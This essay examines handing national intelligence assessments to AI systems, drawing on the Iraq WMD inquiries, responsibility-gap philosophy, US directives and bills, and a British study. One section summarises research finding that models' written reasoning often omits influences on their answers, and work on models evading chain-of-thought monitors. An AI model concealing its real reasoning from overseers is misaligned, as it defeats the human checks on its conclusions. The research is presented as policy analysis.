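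Very few people suffered for the mistake. Tenet resigned in 2004, citing personal reasons, and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. John Scarlett, who had chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, was about to become head of Britain's foreign intelligence service. Butler said publicly that he hoped Scarlett would still take the job, and Scarlett did. When a journalist asked who was to blame, Butler replied that there was "no single individual", according to *What the Butler Committee Saw*, a blog post about the review. The Washington Post reported in 2005 that two of the Army analysts who had misjudged the tubes had received performance awards in each of the previous three years. Voters re-elected both Bush and Tony Blair.

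Some of those who had been right did worse. Cirincione (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, highlighted the commission's account of two CIA analysts who questioned Curveball's reliability and lost their positions for "causing waves".

### The same inquiry without authors

Suppose an AI system had written the October estimate from the same files, and no one had reviewed it before it went to the president. Two years later, a commission wants to know why the estimate was wrong. The commission has nobody to interview about the drafting, but it may have something the real commissioners lacked.

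An inquiry could start with the system's logs, which automatically record what the system searched for, opened and wrote. In 2005 the agencies still had no electronic way to trace which finished papers relied on which sources. With a good log, investigators would not have to rely on anyone's memory of a midnight telephone call. They could see within minutes that the passage on mobile plants came almost entirely from one man, and whether the system had ever opened the notice about the fabricator.

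The commission could also run the system again. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same files can produce different conclusions. Even turning that randomness off may not make the results repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent a model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the arithmetic varied slightly with how many requests the computer was handling together. After they rewrote the software to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical. An intelligence service could make exact replay possible, but it would have to plan for it before anything went wrong.

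The inquiry can use the variation between runs to check whether the president received the system's usual answer. It could not do this with the analysts of 2002, who could not repeat their assessment without knowing how events turned out. If the system judges that Iraq has biological weapons in 930 of 1,000 runs, the president received its usual answer. If it does so in only 300, he received an unusual one, and the fault lies partly in sending out the result of a single run.

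The most informative test would be to change the files. Suppose the commission removes Curveball's reports and the judgement appears in 210 of 1,000 runs instead of 930. Chance would explain at most a few percentage points of that difference, so the judgement depended heavily on him. If the count hardly changes, other sources may be repeating the same story, so the commission would also have to remove sources in combination. The estimate had four human sources on the mobile plants, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations and 16,000 runs. Thirty sources would make more than a billion combinations, and investigators would have to choose which to try.

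They could also test for political influence by adding a memo saying that the president had already decided on war, running the system again and checking whether its conclusions became firmer. The real commission found no evidence of political pressure, but it relied partly on analysts' assurances that pressure had not changed their judgements, and the analysts could have been sincerely mistaken about that.

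All of this requires the government to have kept the exact model, its instructions and the files as they were that day, because a newer version would be a different system from the one that wrote the assessment. Logs also could not recover a warning that never reached the system. The foreign representative spoke frankly over lunch and intended to deny it afterwards. A system that works only from documents would have received the official version, in which Curveball was reliable.

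### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an inquiry would want to read it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far such reasoning can be trusted in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, the model argued for the answer without mentioning the hint.

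In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had learned to explain addition from human texts, separately from how it learned to add.

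However, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that written reasoning is much more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. A long assessment of conflicting reports may well be such a task. The models in all these experiments are also old now. Still, a commission couldn't assume that the paragraph explaining why the tubes were for centrifuges described what had actually produced that conclusion.

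Human explanations have the same weakness. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which people gave confident but wrong accounts of what had influenced them. Shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. CIA analysts who said they trusted Curveball because his reports were detailed may also have trusted him because he confirmed what they already believed, as the commissioners concluded.

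If a model wrote the estimate, investigators can test which evidence its conclusion depended on. If the estimate cites the tubes' fine tolerances as evidence that they were for centrifuges, investigators can loosen the tolerances in the files and run the model again. If the conclusion stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the tolerances. This is a better test than cross-examining a witness. An AI-written assessment can therefore be investigated, contrary to a common claim, provided that the government has kept the model and the files. On many points the investigation would go further than the real ones did.

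### The responsibility gap

Even a perfect reconstruction might leave nobody to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could know how it would behave and had enough control over it. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition, because the manufacturer decided how it would work and the operator chose how to use it. But a machine that learns follows rules that nobody wrote, and neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. The machine can't bear responsibility either, so there will be some actions for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias thought that society must either stop using such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

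He was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use. Most language models stop learning before they are put into use, but his argument still applies because their developers can't reliably predict what conclusions they will produce from a new set of files. In the imagined Iraq case, the developer had never heard of Curveball. The official who bought the system had tested it on other questions, and the president had only read the result.

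One reply is that using an unpredictable machine is itself a decision, and people can answer for it. The owner of a dangerous dog doesn't escape blame by saying that nobody could have known whom it would bite. Sven Nyholm similarly argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that machines such as self-driving cars act under the direction of the people who supervise them and can stop or change them, and that those people are responsible. This seems right about blame, but it changes what the official has to explain. Someone who approved the system can say why they trusted it, but may not know why it accepted Curveball's claims.

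Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), objects that Matthias treats responsibility as one thing. People hold each other responsible in several ways, including asking for reasons, imposing penalties and demanding better conduct, and some of these remain possible when a machine has made the mistake. The Iraq inquiries partly support him. They were good at obtaining reasons and changing procedures but led to few penalties. A commission investigating an AI system could do much the same by testing the system and ordering changes to it.

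Another proposal is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a senior commander could agree to answer for whatever a military robot does. A government could give an intelligence chief the same role, but the chief might become a scapegoat for errors they had no real chance of preventing. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

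In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), an American intelligence analyst, wants the individual analyst to remain responsible. McMahon proposes that anyone who uses AI to develop an assessment must rely on their own judgement and be able to explain the reasoning, evidence and level of confidence. This would avoid making analysts scapegoats, as long as they have time to meet these requirements. McMahon also cites studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgement replace their own.

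Both proposals rule out relying solely on AI. A chief who accepts responsibility in advance and has samples checked later is at step 4 of the scale of delegation, and McMahon's analyst is no higher than step 3. A government that wants somebody to blame will therefore not delegate fully, even if the person it names does very little.

### What people failed to do

Supporters of full delegation can draw the opposite lesson from Iraq. People wrote, reviewed and approved the estimate, and all of its main judgements about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons were wrong. The process had every safeguard that an AI-only system would lack, including named authors, rival agencies and recorded dissent. Software that compared the tubes with Iraq's 1996 declaration would probably have found the match that the Army's specialists missed. It could also have repeated the assessment every day in early 2003,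 while UN inspectors searched Iraq and found little. Butler was surprised that nobody in Britain had re-evaluated the intelligence then.

Fear of blame may have made the estimate worse. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2002 analysts worried about being surprised again. Butler's committee found a similar tendency in Britain to overreact to past errors. An analyst who expects criticism for missing a threat has a reason to exaggerate the next one. A model has no career to protect, although its training could still bias it.

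These are good arguments for using AI to check assessments and do more of the work, but weaker ones for removing people entirely. The State Department's bureau was closer to the truth on nuclear weapons than the majority, and it could say so because it had its own analysts and didn't need the CIA's permission to disagree. The strongest doubts about Curveball came from CIA officers who dealt with the foreign service in person. An AI-only process would need some substitute for that independence and personal contact, and more copies of the same model wouldn't provide it.

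The lack of punishment after 2003 is also relevant to whether leaders would want an AI-only process. Cirincione complained that the commission treated the politicians who ordered the intelligence and presented it to the public as "passive victims" of the people who supplied it. Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports that the Senate committee didn't finish comparing officials' speeches with the intelligence until June 2008, when it concluded that several of their claims about Iraq's weapons lacked support. In the five years before that, the intelligence agencies had taken much of the blame.

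A president who relied on an AI-only estimate would have less protection. If the president blamed the machine for an error, people would ask who decided to trust it, and in a democracy the answer is likely to be the president or someone the president appointed. A dictator who never faces an inquiry has less to fear from that question, but an elected leader has a selfish reason to keep an intelligence chief's name on the assessment, even after the machine has become better at writing it.

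## United States rules that hold people responsible for analysis

No American statute expressly forbids an intelligence agency from sending the president an assessment that nobody wrote or checked. The closest thing to a ban is Directive 505, which the Director of National Intelligence signed in January 2025. It keeps intelligence officers responsible for analysis they do with AI, so an assessment that nobody is responsible for would breach it. But it doesn't require anyone to read an assessment before it goes out. President Trump has also rescinded the presidential memorandum behind it, and the Director could cancel the directive without asking Congress.

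### Answering for a judgement and forming one

A rule requiring an official to answer for a judgement is very different from one requiring the official to form it. Suppose an AI system predicts that Country A will probably blockade Country B's port. An official who only has to answer for that prediction can let the system send it to the president unread, then appear before a congressional committee to explain the error if it proves wrong. An official who has to form the judgement must go through the evidence and decide what Country A's president is likely to do, even if the official reaches the same conclusion as the system.

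On the five-step scale of delegation, a duty to answer for the analysis rules out only step 5, where nobody is involved. A duty to form the judgement also rules out step 4, where people audit samples afterwards. It rules out step 3, where a person approves each paper, unless that person works through the evidence rather than just reading the draft.

American courts have dealt with the same distinction elsewhere in government. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), brokers at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them, arguing that he had not considered the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", although subordinates could sift the evidence first. When the dispute came back in 1941, the Court held that the Secretary should never have had to testify about how he reached his decision. The Secretary had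 a duty to consider the evidence, but courts would rarely check whether he had.

A duty to form intelligence judgements would be at least as hard to enforce, because an official's approval looks the same on paper whether the official spent a day or a minute studying the matter.

### The 2004 act and the law on estimates

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks and the Iraq estimate, created the post of Director of National Intelligence. Section 1019 requires the Director to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources, and consistent with proper standards of analysis. That person or office must regularly review finished intelligence and may not take part in producing any particular paper.

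This is close to a legal description of step 4. An agency could hand all its drafting to AI and still comply, as long as the reviewer kept checking the papers. Congress clearly expected people to write them. For example, the act requires the reviewer to check whether a paper separates the underlying intelligence from analysts' assumptions and judgements, and it gives analysts an official to whom they can complain about political bias. But the act doesn't say that analysts must be human, which Congress had no reason to specify in 2004.

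The U.S. Code's section on the National Intelligence Council is a bigger obstacle, at least for the most formal assessments, because it makes the Council responsible for producing National Intelligence Estimates. A Director who dismissed all the members and had software issue the estimates would be breaking the law. But it would probably be legal to keep a few members and have them issue the software's text in the Council's name, because people can "produce" a document without writing it.

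The section also has no rule on who must write other kinds of paper, and estimates are a small part of what the intelligence agencies send a president. An agency that wanted to try AI-only assessments could start with those other papers.

### Analytic standards and citations

The detailed rules for American analysis are in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which ODNI dates to January 2015. A paper must describe how good its sources are, explain its uncertainties and separate evidence from assumptions and judgements. It must also consider alternative explanations and state whether its conclusions differ from those of earlier papers.

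Most of these are tests of the finished paper, and the results don't depend on who wrote it. In the patrol-boat case, a reader can check whether the paper makes clear that its evidence about the president's intentions comes from one unverified agent. A current language model with good instructions could probably write a paper that passes most of these tests, and would be unlikely to leave out the passage on alternatives.

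Objectivity is harder to judge from the text, because the directive expects analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning. A model probably doesn't meet this standard, given the experiments in which models' written reasoning left out hints that had influenced their answers. But human analysts often fail to meet it too, and an author's lack of self-awareness doesn't make a paper unlawful.

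ODNI's Standard 206-01, from December 2024, covers citations of public and commercial material. Federal News Network reports that the standard applies to all-source analysis and sets out how officers should cite AI-generated reports and AI services, including generative systems. Readers should therefore be able to see when an analyst has relied on a commercial model's summary of Country A's newspapers.

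The standard covers AI as a source that somebody cites. It was not designed for papers written by AI, which could cite every source correctly and still leave readers thinking that a person had written them. MeriTalk adds that agencies often keep their own papers permanently but may keep outside material for a different length of time. A later inquiry might find the assessment in the archive but not the AI-generated summary it relied on.

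### What Directive 505 requires

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the full text of Directive 505. Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended. The directive covers AI that the intelligence agencies develop, buy or use, and section D.6 addresses the role of people.

The main sentence requires that personnel "shall remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive from AI. They must answer for the work, but an officer can be responsible for a paper without having read it, just as a minister can be responsible for a letter that a junior official sent.

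The sentence before it might go further, because it requires AI to "enable and enhance the decisions" of intelligence personnel. A lawyer who read this strictly could argue that a system reporting directly to the president enhances the president's decisions instead, so the directive forbids step 4. Another could reply that an intelligence officer decided to run the system and send out its papers. The wording supports either reading, and an agency's own lawyers would normally choose between them.

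D.6 also does not require a named person for each paper. Another part of the directive requires agencies to have a process for identifying who is accountable when AI produces something inaccurate or unexpected. An agency could meet this requirement by identifying the responsible person only after a mistake, which is weaker than having an intelligence chief accept responsibility in advance.

Another part of D.6 requires that personnel "be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI's findings when appropriate, but it doesn't require them to use that ability. An agency would arguably comply if its system held every paper for an hour and gave the duty officer a button to reject it, even if the officer never opened a paper or pressed the button.

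Agencies must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced what they receive. They can omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. These exceptions could matter a lot in intelligence work, where a label might reveal how an agency processes intercepted messages. When the notice appears, the president learns that AI was involved, but the notice requirement doesn't oblige anyone to check the result.

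The audit rules apply to AI systems rather than to individual assessments. The directive requires agencies to audit their AI periodically for performance and compliance, but does not say how often. Agency staff must be able to review and verify the results. The directive also requires a register of models and, as far as practicable, a traceable link between a system's inputs and outputs. These records would help an inquiry like the one into the Iraq estimate. But the directive does not require agencies to keep retired models, and investigators could not rerun an assessment without the model that was used for it.

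The directive provides for a common framework for managing AI risks, with a set of minimum practices, and an agency can exempt itself from any of them. It has to report the waiver within three days to the chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, who passes it to the civil liberties officer, but it doesn't need permission from either. An agency can't exempt itself from D.6, the duty to answer for its analysis. It would have to persuade the Director to change the directive.

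Only the directive's risk rules apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. This exemption matters little for national assessments, since nobody should be putting secret reports into a free chatbot. The directive also exempts tests of a product that an agency is considering buying, as long as the agency doesn't use the product in its operations. An agency could therefore test a system by having it write assessments alongside its analysts, without applying D.6 to the system's assessments, provided that no leader relied on them.

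### Whether Directive 505 is still in force

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, is no longer in force. Directive 505 was meant to advance the memorandum's goals, and its risk rules came from a framework that accompanied the memorandum. That framework contained the most direct federal rule on AI-only analysis. Under it, agencies could circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output only if they warned readers of this clearly enough.

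The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". That phrase clearly covers the framework that accompanied the Biden memorandum, but it is less clear whether it covers Directive 505.

Directive 505 probably survived Trump's June memorandum. The directive repeatedly cites the earlier memorandum and incorporates its rules, which is a reason to think they fell together, but it rests on separate legal authority, including the National Security Act of 1947 and a section of the fiscal 2023 intelligence act. Trump's memorandum also directs agency heads to update their existing policies once new guidance is out, which would be odd if it had already abolished those policies. The parts of the directive that depend on the old framework, such as the waivers and the impact assessments, have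 lost much of their content, but Section D.6 doesn't depend on that framework.

The Director of National Intelligence must create AI policies and keep them up to date, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, an unofficial copy of the statute behind the directive. The Director still has wide freedom to decide what those policies contain.

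It is hard to tell what has happened since June. The new memorandum called for a general policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days, which meant by early September. ODNI doesn't seem to have published a replacement for Directive 505, but some of the current rules may be secret. ODNI still lists the directive on an archived page, which is weak evidence that it applies today.

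The U.S. Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* page is even less help. It still lists the Biden framework, but under the title "Framework to Advance SI Governance and Risk Management in National Security". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI". Somebody seems to have updated the page's wording without noticing that the president had cancelled the framework.

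Directive 505 also makes the chief AI officer accountable for carrying it out. Haines appointed one, but according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, it was unclear in July 2026 whether anyone was doing the job. If the post is empty, there may be no one accountable for agencies' duty to keep people responsible for AI.

The accountability passage in the new memorandum keeps agency heads responsible for ensuring that AI doesn't censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. This duty covers the lawful use of AI, and would not make anybody answer for a mistaken judgement about a blockade. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when needed. An office that audits a sample of its assessments after sending them out could meet that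 definition.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum preserves clear lines of accountability. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it gives only "lip service" to rights and the law. EPIC is partly right about lost guardrails for AI-only assessments, because the old framework's warning rule is gone. Under that rule, the president would have learned of an AI-only assessment, but the rule would not have prevented one.

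Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was also developing its own framework of policies and standards to speed up the use of AI. The official summary, which CyberScoop quotes, mentions "cybersecurity and other critical technology" but not analysis, so the framework may never have been meant to settle who writes assessments. ODNI doesn't appear to have published a finished version. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director at the time, has since left, and her successor, Jay Clayton, also leads the president's AI task force, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026). The June memorandum gave ODNI a long list of other AI policies to write, and the draft may have become part of that work.

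### The fiscal 2026 act and the Senate's 2027 bill

Congress usually passes an intelligence authorisation act every year, and the fiscal 2026 act became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, each agency head must track and evaluate the performance of the agency's AI. The intelligence committees think this should include tests in real-world conditions and rules for when to retrain or retire a system. Another section requires certain agencies to run a survey on the objectivity of analysis among the people who produce intelligence. The survey would serve no purpose in an agency without analysts, but the act doesn't require agencies to have any.

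The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or S. 4615, would go further by putting analytic standards into statute. Section 603 codifies Directive 203, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The section would require "an analyst" producing an all-source paper to work "with objectivity and with awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning", and the paper to explain "the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment".

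This wording gives opponents of AI-only assessment a decent argument. If the paper on the port has no analyst, it can't explain the analyst's confidence, and a rating produced by software wouldn't be an analyst's. But the bill doesn't define "analyst" or require every paper to have one. It defines a judgement as a conclusion based on intelligence, analysis and assumptions, without mentioning a person. A law requiring drivers to wear seat belts doesn't ban driverless cars, even though the people who wrote it assumed that every car would have a driver. Similarly, Section 603 probably wouldn't ban AI-only assessment unless Congress added a definition.

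The bill would also require most papers to include a section explaining how they meet the main standards. It exempts papers shorter than 300 words and anything for the President's Daily Brief. The second exemption is understandable, since a president has little time for methodology, but it means that some of the most influential papers would not have to include the explanation.

Section 703 covers AI agents, which are systems that choose their own actions and can carry them out on computer systems or data. It excludes any system that "solely generates informational or advisory output for a human operator to act upon". The section doesn't apply if an officer gives a model a folder of reports on the patrol boats and it returns an assessment, but it probably does if the model searches the image database and opens the intercepts by itself.

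The section is mainly about access to secrets. The Director would have to review, among other things, whether agencies can trace an AI agent's actions to a cleared person it acts for, and would then issue guidance on using agents. A person might therefore have to answer for an agent opening an intercept without anyone having to answer for what the agent concluded from it. Section 703 also orders a study of whether agencies should identify intelligence that AI has generated or materially changed. This is a modest step, because Directive 505 already requires agencies to tell recipients about such intelligence, subject to its exceptions.

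Section 705 would give Congress notice of some new uses of AI, but not a veto over them. Twice a year, the Director would report on any "novel use" of AI that an agency was considering for the following year, including its risks and the tests still needed. The reports would be classified, and the requirement would expire in October 2032. An agency might not have to report a plan for AI-only assessments. Part of the definition covers AI capabilities missing from an agency's existing inventory, but the model might already be listed there as a drafting tool, and the agency could argue that letting it reach the conclusions isn't a new capability. The agency would then have to report the change only if it broke a restriction in the inventory or counted as "high-impact" under the executive branch's own policies.

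The bill is stricter about intelligence for lethal targeting. Section 706 requires a label on AI output that goes into such intelligence. The label must identify the system and what it did, name a point of contact, and stay visible to everyone who later handles the material. Section 702 requires a report on how much autonomy AI tools have in this work and whether a person must review their output before it goes out. Senator Mark Kelly wrote the labelling provision, and his office's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill* describes it as covering all outputs from an AI system, but the bill's text is narrower. A paper telling the president that a blockade is likely would not need the label unless agencies could reasonably expect it to help with targeting, even though the president might start a war because of it.

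Section 707 comes closest to addressing that danger. It orders IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, to study how the agencies' use of AI could cause an unintended escalation with another country. The scenarios include analytic judgements that fail to weigh alternative explanations properly and AI use so rushed that nobody can independently verify the results. IARPA would simulate some of these scenarios and look for remedies. The study could produce evidence for a future restriction, but agencies could keep using AI in the meantime.

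The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill in July 2026. Federal News Network reports that it would create a permanent chief AI officer in ODNI, significantly increase funding for access to advanced AI models, and order an evaluation of how AI could help manage the collection of open-source intelligence. These measures mostly encourage adoption, although a chief AI officer established by law would be harder to leave out than one established only by directive. The report does not mention any requirement that a person write or approve an assessment.

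The Senate committee approved S. 4615 by 14 votes to 3 in May and published its report in August. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. The final text could still change a good deal, since the two chambers have to agree on one version.

### Who can change each rule

| Rule | Who can change it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The 2004 act, the law on the National Intelligence Council and the fiscal 2026 act | Congress | A new act, signed by the president or passed over a veto |
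| The June 2026 memorandum | The president | Another memorandum |
| Directives 203 and 505 | The Director of National Intelligence | A new or amended directive |
| Standard 206-01 | ODNI | A new standard |
| Minimum risk practices under Directive 505 | Each agency, for itself | A waiver, reported within three days |
| Section 603, if it becomes law | Congress | A new act; the Director could add to the standards but not contradict them |

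The rules that deal most directly with AI are the easiest to change. Biden's memorandum lasted less than 20 months. After Trump took office, ODNI amended Directive 505 to remove its link to a cancelled diversity order, and could treat this as a "technical" change because the substance stayed the same. Removing D.6 would be a bigger step, but it would still need only the approval of the Director, whom the president can dismiss.

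Under Section 603, a Director acting alone could no longer weaken the analytic standards. But the bill would require analysts to express likelihood in the terms that Directive 203 defines, so a Director might still be able to change what those terms mean.

Courts are unlikely to enforce any of these rules against a president who wants AI-only assessments. Trump's memorandum expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and an outsider would struggle to learn that a secret assessment had no human author, let alone show that it had caused them a specific injury. Enforcement would fall mainly to Congress, which can hold hearings and withhold money, but only if someone tells it what the agencies are doing. The reports on novel uses are therefore valuable despite their modest wording.

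A president could therefore come very close to relying solely on AI without a new statute. The Director would rewrite Directive 505, the reviewer under the 2004 act would keep checking old papers, and a small Council would put its name on the estimates. An agency moving only to step 4 might not need the rewrite, since it could argue that an official who audits the system already "remains responsible" for everything the system sends.

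## A British study of whether decision-makers would trust AI-assisted assessments

American law would let a determined president come close to AI-only assessment, but leaders also have to be willing to act on its findings. In 2023 two British bodies commissioned research on that willingness: the Joint Intelligence Organisation, whose staff write most of the Joint Intelligence Committee's papers, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reported the results for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Senior officials were willing to treat an AI system's findings as a reason to investigate, but not as sufficient grounds for a serious decision.

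The officials gave these views in January 2024, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with current models.

### The interviews and the exercise

Over seven months, the researchers interviewed 30 people, individually or in focus groups. Most were intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other government officials. The researchers then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies talked through an invented crisis about the security of an election. The officials received assessments supposedly based on the output of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories such as genuine and fake. The researchers had made up the classifier and its results but kept them technically plausible.

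Sixteen people in one exercise is a small sample, and Hughes and colleagues warn that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. An official who wants to look careful in front of colleagues will ask more questions than one reading a paper alone.

The study's use of a classifier matters more for applying the results today. A classifier gives only a label and perhaps a score, whereas a current language model can write the whole assessment and answer questions about it. The officials might have trusted a language model more, perhaps wrongly, because a fluent explanation can be reassuring even when it is false.

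### What the officials would accept

The officials examined the AI-based findings much more closely than they normally examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose workings nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources, secret or public, to back up its findings.

The decision-makers had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to explain what caused them. Lieutenant General Matthew Jones (2026), in *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, gave an example that supports this distinction. In the early 1980s, KGB officers in London had to count the lights that stayed on late at the Ministry of Defence, on the theory that more lights meant a greater chance that Britain was planning an attack. A camera and simple software could now count them perfectly, but the number is useless unless you know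 why people are working late. Jones, who often works late in the same building, doubts that it was ever a good indicator.

The exercise also showed how an AI-based paper can change who has influence in a meeting. Officials who understood the technology led the discussion, and the others were left out of parts of it. One of them admitted knowing "so little about AI" that they lacked the confidence to decide. That official may have known more than anyone else in the room about elections or the country under suspicion. Hughes and colleagues compare the problem with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Boris Johnson, then prime minister, struggled to understand his scientific advisers' statistics.

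### What they wanted to be told

Only a minority of the officials asked for technical details, such as how the developers had trained the model and where people had used it before. Several others wanted an authoritative body to approve models and state their strengths and weaknesses. The group thought it essential to have a technical expert in the room, and one official would not have made a policy decision without talking to one first.

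Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical information in stages before it reaches decision-makers. The analyst starts with detailed measures of the model's errors and information about its training data, then reduces these to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for how consistent it has been. The analyst combines the two into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which helps in choosing the intelligence paper's likelihood terms and overall confidence level. Most ministers will see only those terms and that confidence level.

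Reducing an AI system's performance to a single accuracy figure can mislead a minister. Suppose a classifier examines 2,000 videos about an election, 100 of which a foreign service has faked. It catches 90 of the fakes and wrongly flags 95 of the 1,900 genuine videos. It has labelled 1,895 videos correctly, so its accuracy is about 95 per cent. But only 90 of the 185 videos it flagged, or 49 per cent, are fake. A minister who is about to accuse a foreign government over one flagged video needs the 49 per cent figure and would be badly misled by the 95 per cent. An analyst who knows what the minister intends to do with the answer can prevent this. Software could do the same arithmetic if somebody specified which question the minister was asking.

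Interviewees generally agreed that most finished papers need only say that AI had played a part, and that some uses might not need mentioning. One worried that describing a tool in detail would lead readers to give it too much weight. American agencies, by contrast, must normally label material that AI has substantially influenced, with exceptions for secrecy. The British approach relies more on analysts. Hughes and colleagues hold them responsible for checking and allowing for the model's error rates, so nobody would allow for those errors if no analyst read the paper.

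Their recommendations mostly follow from this. They wanted the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment to write guidance on how to describe AI-related uncertainty and when to mention AI. They also wanted training for analysts and decision-makers, technical annexes for readers who ask for them, and short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings. Their most ambitious proposal was a formal accreditation programme. AI systems would have to meet minimum standards of robustness, security and transparency, and each organisation would test a system on the particular problem it wanted to solve.

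In the government's press release, *AI will be key to future national security decision making* (2024), the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider" the findings. The government lost a general election less than three months later.

### The duty of comprehensive coverage

The study also includes an argument for using AI, though it is easy to exaggerate. Under Britain's Common Analytical Standards, the professional rules for assessment staff, analysis should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI can be shown to provide insights that other methods can't, an office that chooses not to use it breaks the rule on comprehensiveness.

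In the patrol-boat case, suppose the services hold 40,000 intercepted messages from Country A's navy and the analysts have time to read 2,000. The order cancelling leave is among the 38,000 they don't read. If available software would have found it, the office can hardly call its coverage comprehensive. The duty to consider all the material used to mean all that people could read, and software has raised that limit. One interviewee warned that failing to use AI on the growing volume of data could lead to an "intelligence failure".

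This is a good argument for letting AI search, but AI search also has a weakness. Hughes and colleagues point out that a system tuned to familiar patterns may keep looking in the wrong place. An office could process all 40,000 intercepts and still miss the important one because it resembled nothing in the training data.

It is a much weaker argument for letting AI make the judgement. Comprehensiveness is one of eight standards, and the researchers concluded that relying solely on systems nobody can interpret would pose serious problems for rigour, transparency and the checking of sources. An office can read the machine's judgement alongside its own without sending it to ministers unchecked. That would answer supporters of delegation, who could object that ignoring the machine's judgements would also lack rigour if they were more accurate.

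The standard on timeliness could gradually lead an office to delegate more to AI. The researchers note that checking AI output by hand may use up all the time that AI saves. An office that has to cover more material every year, at the same speed and with the same staff, will be tempted to check less of that output. Without anyone proposing it, the office could reach step 4 of the scale of delegation, where people only audit samples afterwards.

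### British positions since 2024

British officials now talk about AI as something the intelligence services already use. In a May 2026 lecture, GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler spoke of embedding the most advanced AI "deeper into our operations", Professional Security reports. Her examples were improving algorithms, translating foreign languages and finding needles in haystacks. The last two are searching and sorting, the first step of delegation. SecurityWeek's *UK Cyberspying Chief Calls AI 'an Unstoppable Force' and Warns About Russia* adds that GCHQ plans to build AI agents into cyber defence that works at machine speed. A network under attack may have to react before a person can read the warning. National assessments are rarely that urgent, so the need for speed doesn't justify leaving people out of them.

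Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, has said that some intelligence processes now take hours instead of weeks (City AM, *UK defence chief*). Tony Blair wants the government to go further with AI. The former prime minister warns politicians of "profound and compounding disadvantage" if they fail to adapt (Harding, 2026, *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*).

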